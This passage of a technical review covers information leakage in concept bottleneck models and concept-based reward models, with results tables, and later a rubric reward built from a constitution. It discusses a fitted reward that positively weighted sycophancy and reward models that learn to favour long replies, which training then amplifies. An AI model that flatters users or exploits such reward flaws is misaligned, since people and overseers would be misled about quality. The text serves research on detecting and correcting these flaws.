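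Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add the reverse requirement, that the score be predictable from the label. If every polite reply gets the same score, the score can't also reveal which replies are long. In the notation of information theory, the goal is

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

where Zⱼ is the score for concept j, X the input and Cⱼ the true label. To someone who already knows the label, the score then reveals nothing more about the input.

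This quantity is hard to calculate, so Almudévar and colleagues minimize an upper bound on it:

1. The encoder computes a value fⱼ(x) for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The result is the score.
2. Each label has a fixed target m(cⱼ), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A multiple-choice concept has a separate target for each option, and the target for a continuous concept is three times its label.
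3. The penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the noisy score and a bell curve around the target. Both curves have the same width, so the penalty is simply (fⱼ(x) − m(cⱼ))² / 2.

The encoder and head then train together on

task loss + β · concept loss + γ · sum of the penalties,

where β and γ are weights that the designer chooses.

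Suppose the encoder computes 3.4 for polite long replies and 2.6 for polite short ones. Each value is 0.4 from its target, so the penalty is 0.08. The penalty is also an upper limit on the extra information, equivalent to about 0.12 bits, compared with the full bit that leaked in the opening section's politeness example. This limit depends on the noise, which mostly hides the 0.8 difference between the two values. Without noise, even a tiny difference would reveal a reply's length, so a builder who switches the noise off after training loses the guarantee.

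Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some properties off the concept list and estimating how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the labels did. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with minimal models trained with a weak and a strong penalty.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, weak | Leakage, strong | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, weak | Accuracy, strong |
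|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage and accuracy collapsed. This is expected because the named concepts in these datasets carry little information about the output, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must have come from leaked information. On the real photographs, the penalty had much less effect. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy on the everyday objects was also only about 85 percent, so patterned errors may have carried some of the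 remaining information.

For 3D shapes with a weak penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5 percent, yet the model identified every shape, even though the named concepts allow an accuracy of only about 30 percent. The scores must therefore have contained the shape. The leakage measure did not detect this because it covered the colors of the floor and wall but not the output itself. A builder should therefore also compare the model's accuracy with the maximum that the labels allow.

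Ordinary models also kept information that was useless for the task. On the 3D shapes, their scores reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6 percent, although orientation had nothing to do with the output. The minimal models removed this information completely, even with a weak penalty. Concept accuracy never fell by more than half a point.

The fixed targets also simplify intervention. An expert who knows a concept is present sets its score to 3, whereas Koh and colleagues had to take an extreme value from the training data. On the everyday-object and bird datasets, minimal models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, while correcting several concepts could make an ordinary model worse. On the animal dataset, where little information had leaked, all the models responded about equally well.

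Choosing γ is harder. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the Oracle Impurity Score as a guide because it tended to rise and fall with leakage in their experiments. But Parisini and colleagues found that this score could not reliably separate leaky models from better ones, so testing for leakage directly is safer.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize all the information that the scores carry about the input. This includes information about the concept itself, which they rely on the concept loss to preserve. They report less leakage and often higher accuracy. For example, a soft joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 72.7 percent on birds, though several models became slightly less accurate on the animal photographs. Higher accuracy is not itself evidence of less leakage, since leakage can also raise accuracy.

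### Decision trees that show where a model uses leaked information

A designer may accept some leakage if people can see where it affects decisions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) first trains a decision tree on true yes-or-no concept labels. Each path through this tree ends in a group of examples that the tree can't usefully divide further. The method then tries to divide each group again using the soft scores of the concepts on its path. The minimum group size stays the same, so a new division is possible only because the soft scores contain information that the labels don't.

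In one case, a tree with 45 bird concepts could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by testing whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70 percent. A person can read that rule and decide whether to allow it.

The method also measures how much information each new split adds. On handwritten digits, it extended 3 of 15 paths when the encoder had learned only from concept labels. The path that gained the most information gained 0.23 bits, and its accuracy rose from 45 to 58 percent. With a jointly trained encoder, the method extended 6 paths, and the same path gained 0.97 bits and reached 81 percent accuracy. A tree that searches many thresholds will find small gains by chance, so a tester should confirm them on new examples.

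Confining leakage to a few paths gives up most of the accuracy it provides. With 45 bird concepts, the hard tree was right 46.5 percent of the time, the extended tree 47.4 percent and a tree that could use soft scores everywhere 55.6 percent. An unconstrained network reached 84.4 percent. (Ragkousis and Parbhoo abbreviate their method to MCBM, as do Almudévar and colleagues, but the two methods are unrelated.)

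### Supervising hierarchical concepts with the class label

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to remove irrelevant concepts, which can carry information even as yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 lists five visible parts of each class, such as a bird's beak, and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class. Each training image gets labels only from its own class's list. For each part, a vision-language model picks the two descriptions that best match the image as labels. The bottleneck model adds up each class's concept scores and picks the class with the highest total, so it has no trained decision head.

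Accuracy on birds was 86.0 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for an unconstrained model. To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts and measured how fast accuracy fell, expecting it to fall quickly in a model with meaningful concepts. It fell fastest in their model. A model with random concepts still classified about 90 percent of flower photographs correctly after losing the most important tenth of its concepts.

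This evidence does not support the claim in the title. The removal test measures how widely a model spreads its evidence, and a model that leaked the answer through a few concepts would pass it. The scores in the sum are probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, and the encoder trains partly on the class loss, so it can raise every score on the correct class's list. The labels also depend on the class. If "pointed beak" is on the list for one species but not another, an image of the other species counts as a "no" even when its beak is visibly pointed. The encoder then learns to recognize the species first, which changes what the concept means.

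### Keeping a residual layer from repeating the concepts

A residual layer carries information that the named concepts miss, but it can also duplicate the concepts, which lets the head make predictions without using them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compares three ways to prevent this. The first penalizes correlation between the residual layer and the concepts. The second, *whitening*, transforms the concept and residual values so that they are uncorrelated. The third penalizes an estimate of mutual information, which also covers relationships that correlation misses.

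In all their models, the head was trained on true concepts, and the task loss could change the residual layer but not the concept scores. They tested each model with its own concept scores, with true concepts, and with wrong concepts copied from another image chosen at random. For the photographs of everyday objects, the only concept was the object's broad category, one of 20. Each category contained five classes, so guessing from the category alone would give 20 percent accuracy.

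| Method | Objects: own scores | Objects: true | Objects: wrong | Birds: own scores | Birds: true | Birds: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 79% | 94% | 61% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Mutual information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

Without a remedy, giving the head a wrong category lowered its accuracy on the objects by only one percentage point, so it was hardly using the concept. The two correlation-based methods did not fix this. With the mutual information penalty, a wrong category cut accuracy to 8 percent and the correct one raised it to 83 percent. Supplying correct concepts improved every model, including those that mostly ignored them, so testing only with corrected concepts would not have revealed the problem.

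The mutual information penalty reduced accuracy by three points on birds and five on the knee x-rays. It also works poorly when the concept labels are unreliable. With the original, noisier bird labels, it made the head rely more on bad concepts and reduced accuracy slightly, even after correction.

These results raise doubts about the robot tag policy of Zabounidis and colleagues, which relied on whitening. In the two-against-two game, its residual layer had 23 unnamed numbers, compared with nine for the named concepts, and the researchers whitened only partially because stronger whitening made training unstable. The policy may have been able to choose actions largely without using its concepts. A simple test would be to give it wrong concept values and see whether its actions change.

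### Recent work on the concept encoder

Some models compute concept scores as weighted sums of a pretrained network's features, then compute the output as a weighted sum of the scores. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that these two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the features. With enough concepts, the output layer can undo the concept layer and use the original features directly. Such models classified 100 kinds of object with more than 85 percent accuracy even when the concepts were replaced with terms from Roman law or random strings of letters.

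Their remedy adds a nonlinear step inside the encoder, which prevents this shortcut. With this change, replacing the concept names with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. But the model still did far better than the 1 percent expected from guessing, so its concept scores must have carried much information unrelated to the concepts' names. The change makes the choice of concepts matter but does not stop leakage.

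Tapli and colleagues recover some of the accuracy lost to a bottleneck by training the head to imitate an unconstrained classifier. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the unconstrained classifier. They warn that the resulting models still need testing for leakage. The warning is sensible because imitation further rewards the head for using any information the scores contain.

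*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025, revised in 2026) addresses encoders that respond to the wrong part of an image. It adds a loss that sorts the encoder's internal filters into groups, so that filters respond similarly within a group and differently across groups. This is meant to make each concept depend on one coherent group. On bird images, the loss raised task accuracy from 65.3 to 68.7 percent and barely changed concept accuracy, which went from 90.8 to 90.6 percent.

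When the researchers hid the background, an ordinary bottleneck lost 40 percent of its task accuracy on animals and the new model lost 29 percent. On birds, the losses were 45 and 41.5 percent. With a tenth of the bird concept labels, the new model kept 92 percent of its task accuracy, while the ordinary model kept 16 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues say that they did not measure leakage directly. Their method is promising for making encoders less sensitive to irrelevant context, but they have not yet shown that it reduces leakage.

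### Applying the remedies to policies and reward models

Nearly all of these results come from classifiers. Researchers have tried only a few of the remedies in policies or reward models, often only in part.

| Remedy | Policies | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final training signal out of the encoder | Tried in LICORICE and in one of Grupen's kitchens | Tried in compositional preference models; partly in ArmoRM |
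| Hard scores | Tried in LICORICE for multiple-choice concepts | Proposal |
| Autoregressive encoder | Proposal | Proposal |
| Penalty from minimal models | Proposal | Proposal |
| Trees that locate leakage | Proposal | Proposal |
| Concepts supervised by the correct output | Proposal | Proposal |
| Decorrelation | Whitening tried in robot tag | ArmoRM subtracts verbosity |

In a policy, the most useful step is probably to keep the reward signal from changing the concept encoder. The builder trains the encoder on concept labels, then treats its scores as fixed inputs while the head learns from reward. PPO also learns to estimate future reward, and that training must not change the encoder either. LICORICE uses this method, with new labels in each round, and lost almost no reward. Grupen found little loss in the simplest kitchen. Neither project measured how much leakage the method prevented.

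For a reward model, the equivalent is to train the concept scorer without preference labels, freeze it, and use the preferences only to fit the weights on the concept scores. Compositional preference models do this. ArmoRM does it only in part, because it computes its scores from a network that had already been trained on preferences. A builder could start from a language model without that training, but it is unknown how much accuracy this would lose.

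Experiments with sequential training showed that freezing the encoder doesn't stop a head from exploiting information already in soft scores. Independent training would go further by training the head on true concept values and switching to the encoder's scores only afterwards. A policy's head could learn from the simulator's concept values, and a reward model's weights could be learned from pairs of replies that have both human concept ratings and a preference. For continuous concepts, the builder could also round each score to the precision of its label, such as the nearest pixel for the height of a ball. These steps are proposals, and a head trained on perfect concepts may perform badly when the encoder makes mistakes.

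The penalty from minimal models would need to change to work in CB-RM. CB-RM already represents each score as a normal distribution, but its labels compare two replies, so a single reply has no target score. The penalty could instead apply to the difference between the two replies' scores. If the labelers judged two replies equally helpful and the model scored them 1.2 and 0.7, the penalty would push the scores together, even when people preferred the longer reply. It would not correct a bias in the labels, such as a tendency to rate long replies as more helpful.

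## Deciding whether to allow some leakage when concepts are missing

Removing leakage can make a model much less accurate when the concept list leaves out something important. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that builders often shouldn't accept that loss, because some leakage is harmless and a small change to training encourages the harmless kind. Whether this is good advice depends on what the builder wants from the bottleneck, which may be accuracy, the ability to correct the model by hand, or a guarantee that the model ignores certain information.

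### The argument from incomplete lists

Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A classifier with no concept for scales will have trouble recognizing reptiles, and better training can't help if the decision head never receives the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that users dislike losing accuracy, even for a model they understand better. A builder therefore has to let the missing information reach the head by another route, or accept that concept models are too inaccurate for most real tasks.

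The other route is usually a side channel, or a vector for each concept with room for more than the concept itself. To say when this is harmless, Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of concept i into two parts. C̄ᵢ is the part that a person overwrites when correcting the concept, and Rᵢ is a remainder that the correction leaves alone. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The leakage is *benign* if two conditions hold:

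- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the output that is in the input but not in the concept labels.
- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a person can overwrite adds as much information about the output as the true label would add to the other labels.

Suppose an x-ray model has "bone spurs" as its only concept, but severity also depends on lost cartilage. Sufficiency requires the remainder to encode the cartilage loss. Localization requires the information about spurs to be only in the part that a radiologist can change. If the remainder also encoded spurs, the head could keep using that information after the radiologist set "bone spurs" to absent.

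### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual joint loss:

L_int = average task loss when every concept is set to its true value.

Each training example now goes through the head twice, once with the model's own concept scores and once with the labels. The side channel stays active both times. For a concept embedding model, this added about 10 percent to the training time.

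The link to sufficiency has a short proof. With the standard classification loss and a head flexible enough to predict as well as possible, the lowest value L_int can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the output:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. If the labels leave two bits of uncertainty and the remainders remove 1.5 of them, the loss can't fall below 0.5 bits.

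There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga instead argues from the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions. If training keeps supplying a concept's true value in one fixed place, the simplest head reads it there, and the encoder does not need to learn a second copy. In a supporting experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on bird photographs without any concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with concept labels when computing L_int. After training, correcting those neurons improved the network's predictions, and their uncorrected values predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 percent.

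The method needs some leaked information to remain after a person corrects a concept. When each concept is a single number, the correction overwrites any information leaked through it. On animal photographs with 9 of the 85 concepts, jointly trained models of this kind started out more accurate than the non-leaky model, but correcting their concepts initially lowered their accuracy.

### What the bird experiment measured

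The main experiment kept a random quarter of the bird concept groups, leaving 22 concepts in seven groups. The leaky model had 22 concept scores and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The non-leaky model had only the 22 scores and was trained independently. The leaky model identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for the non-leaky one. Their concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 percent. Correcting more of the leaky model's concepts also made it more accurate, but this did not happen when the same model was trained without L_int.

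To check whether the two heads used the concepts in the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the heads shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky model.

This shows that the two heads rank the named concepts similarly, but not how much of each decision the concepts determine, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. For at least a quarter of the birds, the leaky model was right and the non-leaky one was wrong. Their concept scores were about equally good, so the unnamed numbers probably explain why the leaky model got these birds right.

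The accuracy gap is also weaker evidence of missing concepts than it seems. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) made a 22-concept bird task by the same procedure. A linear head trained on the true concept labels reached 84.9 percent accuracy, while a non-leaky model using its own hard scores reached 47.9 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from wrong concept scores rather than missing concepts. Errors compound across concepts, so a model that gets each of seven groups right 90 percent of the time, independently, gets all seven right for only 48 percent of birds.

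The case for allowing leakage is stronger on their animal photographs. With 9 concepts, a linear head given the true concept labels reached 76.2 percent, while a model with a side channel reached 91.8 percent using its own concept scores. Better concept scores alone would probably not close that gap. A builder can make the same comparison before adding a side channel. If a head trained on true concepts does much better than the current model, the encoder needs improving first. This may be hard, though, since a model that accounted for correlations between the bird concepts gained only about one point.

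### Correcting only some of the concepts

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that sufficiency and localization don't make corrections safe. Their proof uses a small artificial model in which a listed concept C and an unlisted factor U are each 0 or 1, and the correct output is C + bU, with b = 3, for example. The side channel stores whether U equals the model's *score* for C, rather than U itself, and the head works out U by combining that information with the score.

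Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, but the model scores C as 0. The side channel stores "equal", so the head computes U as 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. When a person corrects the score to 1, the side channel still stores "equal", so the head computes U as 1 and outputs 4, an error of 3. Localization holds exactly in this model, and sufficiency holds almost exactly if the score is rarely wrong.

L_int would penalize this model, because its errors are large when the concepts are correct. Espinosa Zarlenga also warned that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee that corrections work, since whether they work also depends on the head. The proof is therefore mainly a reason not to approve a model just because it meets the two conditions.

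But L_int trains the model only on its own scores and on fully corrected ones, not on partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on the birds with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting every concept slightly lowered the average task loss. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the loss was higher at some point than with no corrections.

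Adding a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. Even an increase of 0.0054 is small next to the 0.0198 that full correction added in models trained without either penalty. These are averages over many images, so they could hide larger harm in individual cases. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what mattered.

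Marcou and colleagues try to solve the problem by letting a correction also change the side channel. Their model learns how the unnamed numbers in the side channel vary with the concepts. When a person corrects a concept, the model shifts the unnamed numbers that usually change with that concept. The model still needed L_int, because without it, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 unnamed numbers.

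### When conditions change

A side channel can also fail when the input differs from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, give the example of a noisy x-ray in which a radiologist can still see the bone spurs and correct the concept scores. In a plain bottleneck model, correcting every concept gives the head the same input it would get from a clean scan. In a leaky model, the head also receives side-channel values computed from the noisy image. These values may be unlike any in training, and nobody can correct them. The paper calls this *leakage poisoning*.

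One set of experiments added black and white specks to photographs. On a bird classification task with missing concepts, corrupting 5 percent of the pixels cut a concept embedding model's accuracy from 74.4 to 24.1 percent before any concepts were corrected. In these experiments, correcting every concept made plain bottleneck models as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models remained much less accurate on the noisy images.

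To limit leakage, MixCEM represents each concept by a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and H(p̂) is the uncertainty in bits. The model keeps 71 percent of that part when p̂ is 0.95, but only 3 percent when p̂ is 0.6. Noise in an image should make the encoder less certain, which would remove most of the leakage. On noisy animal photographs with few concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after concept corrections was up to about 48 percent higher than that of a concept embedding model.

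MixCEM is still far from robust. Its accuracy with 5 percent noise was 29.7 percent before corrections. The gate also relies on the encoder's uncertainty to block leaked information, so the information will get through when the encoder makes high-confidence predictions about an unfamiliar image.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* also proposes a useful standard for any model that people will correct. Under any conditions, the corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. If it isn't, the side channel is hurting accuracy more than it helps.

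### Explanations and shortcuts

Anyone who has the scores and the head can recompute a non-leaky model's output, but not a leaky model's. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that every model with an incomplete concept list has this problem, since even a non-leaky one can't fully explain its predictions. This is unconvincing because, even if missing concepts prevent a non-leaky model from finding the right answer, the answer it gives still follows entirely from its scores.

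Espinosa Zarlenga's other, stronger reply is that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often explain only part of their own reasoning. How useful a partial explanation is depends on whether the missing part determined the output. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest a test that can help check this by replacing the side channel's values with those from another input. If the output often changes, the concept scores leave out something important.

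The third objection is that the leaked information may be a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such safety concerns legitimate and writes that "we will not aim to disprove their validity in this work". The definition of benign leakage makes the concern more serious, because sufficiency requires the remainders to contain *everything* in the input that helps predict the output beyond the concepts. If a hospital's label on the film predicts severity, or if raters prefer long replies, a model can be sufficient only by encoding the label or the length. Benign leakage is meant to leave a model accurate and correctable, but it can still contain unintended cues.

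An experiment in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* suggests that training with corrections doesn't remove this risk. The backgrounds of the bird photographs matched the species in training but not in testing. When some concepts were missing and all the others were corrected, a leaky model trained on simulated corrections scored more than 10 points below MixCEM on the test photographs, probably because it relied more on the background.

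### Whether people benefit from correcting concepts

Much of the case for benign leakage rests on keeping models correctable, so it matters whether people make good corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two studies. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model, which had six concepts in its bottleneck, was right about eight of them.

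| What participants received | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts helped a little at most, and neither study found a significant overall difference between seeing them and seeing only the model's answer. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86 percent, significantly higher than with the answer alone, but the people who remained may simply have been more motivated.

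Participants changed only 22 percent of the wrong concept values for the emails and 33 percent for the sparrows, so partial correction is the normal case. They also changed 9 percent of the correct values for the emails and 5 percent for the sparrows. Combined with the average number of changes per person, these figures imply that nearly two thirds of the changes to email concepts were made to values that were already right, compared with about a fifth for the sparrows. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more subjective than sparrow concepts such as chest color. "Helpful" and "honest" are probably closer to the email concepts.

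These studies used independently trained models with no side channel, so their results are not direct evidence about leaky models. But L_int assumes that the person supplies true values, which seems doubtful for subjective concepts.

### Choosing for a policy or a reward model

If accuracy is the only aim, there is little reason to forbid leakage. In the simulated robot tag games, a side channel made up for some of the missing concepts, but the results varied greatly between training runs, and naming all five concepts worked much better. When the builder knows which concepts are missing, adding them is better than relying on a side channel. A reward model used only to predict preferences may not need a bottleneck, though concept labels can still be useful as extra training data.

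If people are going to correct the model, some leakage is acceptable, but only after tests with partial corrections and changed conditions. In the tag experiment with real robots, for example, correcting the concepts helped only the policy without a side channel, probably because, as Zabounidis and colleagues point out, nobody can correct the errors in a residual layer. This looks like leakage poisoning in a policy, although the test was small and the training did not include L_int. Also, an algorithm made the corrections at every step, which a person could do only where decisions are slow, as in insulin dosing.

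Nobody seems to have tried L_int on a policy. PPO learns from the agent's own play, so the agent would have to play some training games with the simulator's true concepts in place of its own concept scores. The builder could add the loss from those games to the joint loss that Grupen used. Replacing only a random subset of the scores in some of those games would prepare the policy for partial corrections.

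For a reward model such as CB-RM, the equivalent would be to replace the differences between two replies' concept scores with the labelers' judgments, then compute the Bradley-Terry loss. Laguna and colleagues deliberately collect only a few concept labels for each pair, so most of these substitutions would be partial, and the second penalty from Verghese and colleagues would be worth adding. CB-RM has a single score for each concept and no side channel that depends on the reply, so correcting a score would erase whatever had leaked into it, as happened in the animal models.

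If the builder needs to guarantee that a model does not use certain information, they should allow neither leakage nor a side channel. A Pong policy can still use the enemy paddle after it is deleted from the concept list if a side channel receives the whole screen. Similarly, if people prefer long replies, a side channel trained on their choices will probably learn to reward length, even if the named scores exclude it. Hard scores and independent training are the better starting point here, though the builder has to accept lower accuracy until someone finds and names the missing concepts.

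A reward model also allows a compromise that makes the unnamed part visible:

r(x, y) = w · c(x, y) + s(x, y),

where s is a single unnamed score. Suppose the named concepts put reply A ahead by 0.4 and s puts reply B ahead by 0.9. B wins by 0.5, and anyone reading the breakdown can see that the named concepts favored A. The builder can count how often this happens and send those pairs to a person. The count is meaningful only if the preference data can't change the concept scores, since otherwise the same information could leak into c. Even then, it shows how often the unnamed score decides, but not what that score has learned to reward.

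## Training a model against a concept-based reward

Developers build reward models mainly to train other models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes replies. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Because the replies change in response to the scores, a flaw in the reward model that hardly matters on a fixed set of replies can end up affecting most of what the policy writes.

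We can calculate the size of this effect for the usual kind of training, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight on that penalty and π₀ is the original policy, the best possible policy is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

In the earlier worked example, length alone added half a point to a reply's reward. When a reward model compares two replies, half a point multiplies the longer one's odds of winning by e^0.5, about 1.6. At the optimum of training with β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds that the policy writes the longer reply rather than the other by e^5, about 148. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but moves toward it.

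### Turning a constitution into a reward

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a rubric reward from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to set out how its model Claude should behave. A rubric reward is a weighted sum of the scores a language model assigns on written criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 criteria. Each covers a single behavior, and a higher score always means more of that behavior. Overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback therefore have separate criteria.

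Some behaviors don't show in a single reply. For example, praise for a poem may be sincere, or the model may only be agreeing with the user. For three criteria, including sycophancy and discrimination, the grader also gets a fresh reply to the same prompt with the user's opinion or the person's demographic details removed. It then scores how much the two replies differ in substance.

The experiments covered political questions, harmful requests, feedback on texts and job recommendations. Many criteria rarely apply to such tasks, so Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of them. They kept the criteria they planned to adjust and those whose scores had an entropy of at least 0.47 bits in at least one task, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no criterion that applies to one reply in ten. They then followed the same steps for each of three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

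1. Collect between two and nine replies to each prompt that differ in the behavior of interest.
2. Have the model score every reply on the 89 criteria.
3. Give the same model the full constitution and have it pick the best reply, then the best of the rest, until it has ranked them all.
4. Fit one weight per criterion so that the weighted sums predict these rankings.
5. Adjust some of the weights, pick the reply with the highest reward for each of a new set of prompts, and fine-tune the model to imitate the picks.

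The fourth step uses the *Plackett-Luce* model, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule from pairs to rankings. It builds a ranking by picking replies one at a time, from best to worst. At each pick, the probability of choosing a remaining reply is proportional to exp(reward). If three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the first reply first is 0.67 and the probability of picking the second reply next is 0.73, so the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

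Changing the weights had the intended effects. Putting more weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, even on seven groups of political issues excluded from training. Putting more weight on helpfulness made the models' replies to harmful requests more helpful and more harmful. The two adjustments were largely independent, though extra weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal.

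The evidence for the weights is fairly thin. Gaebler and colleagues fitted all 89 from about 800 rankings per model, and the model that did the ranking also did the scoring, so the same bias could affect both. On harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five existing reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45.

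### A positive weight on sycophancy

The fitted reward for Gemma had a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution Gemma consulted for its rankings discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model might have contained the same incentive without any number showing it.

In a weighted sum, a positive weight on sycophancy rewards sycophantic replies whatever the weight's origin, so there was good reason to correct it. The weight doesn't prove that Gemma favored such replies, since correlated criteria can give a weight a misleading sign, as with readability in the compositional preference models.

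Gaebler and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty:

r′ = r − β · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence).

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate replies. With β = 1, one extra point of sycophancy lowers the reward by one standard deviation. *Performative independence* means shifting a judgment away from what the user wants to hear. Penalizing sycophancy alone could have favored models that contradict people for the sake of it.

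To test the result, Gaebler and colleagues asked the trained models to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user had said "I like this" or "I dislike this". Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. This was also true for written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. They attribute the remaining difference partly to grading errors. They got similar results when they refitted the reward so that desirable behaviors couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights.

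### A bias that the rubric could not express

Correcting a weight works only for behaviors on the list, but a rubric can also block a bias nobody has noticed if its scores lack the information the bias depends on. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this idea on 1,112 applications to a master's program, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers raised the men's scores by an average of b points, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained models to predict the altered scores.

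To measure bias, they compared a model's predictions for two versions of each application, one rewritten to look male and one to look female. For a model that predicts the altered scores as well as its input allows, the average difference is

bias = bias₀ + 2b · d.

The first term is the bias of a model trained on the unaltered scores. The factor d measures how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the model's input, that the applicant is a man. If the input contains no information about gender, d is zero and none of the added bias reaches the model.

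The value of d was 0.912 with ordinary text embeddings, which summarize a document as a long list of numbers. Isley and colleagues had left out the gender field, but a simple model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent. Since bias₀ was −0.67, adding two points for men and subtracting two for women should favor men by 4 · 0.912 − 0.67, or about 3 points. The measured bias was close to such predictions. When b was 2.5, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women. Replacing the embeddings with hundreds of rubric scores, for criteria such as coursework and work experience, reduced the disparity and improved the quality of the selected group.

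Gaebler and colleagues applied the same idea to rewards. Their models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns varied. The researchers reversed each preference that went against gender stereotypes with probability q. The share of preferences that fit the stereotype rose from 52–58 percent at q = 0 to 100 percent at q = 1. They then trained five ordinary reward models and the rubric reward on the altered preferences, and used each to select replies for fine-tuning.

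As q rose, the policies trained with ordinary reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The same happened when the policies recommended films, which they had not been trained to do.

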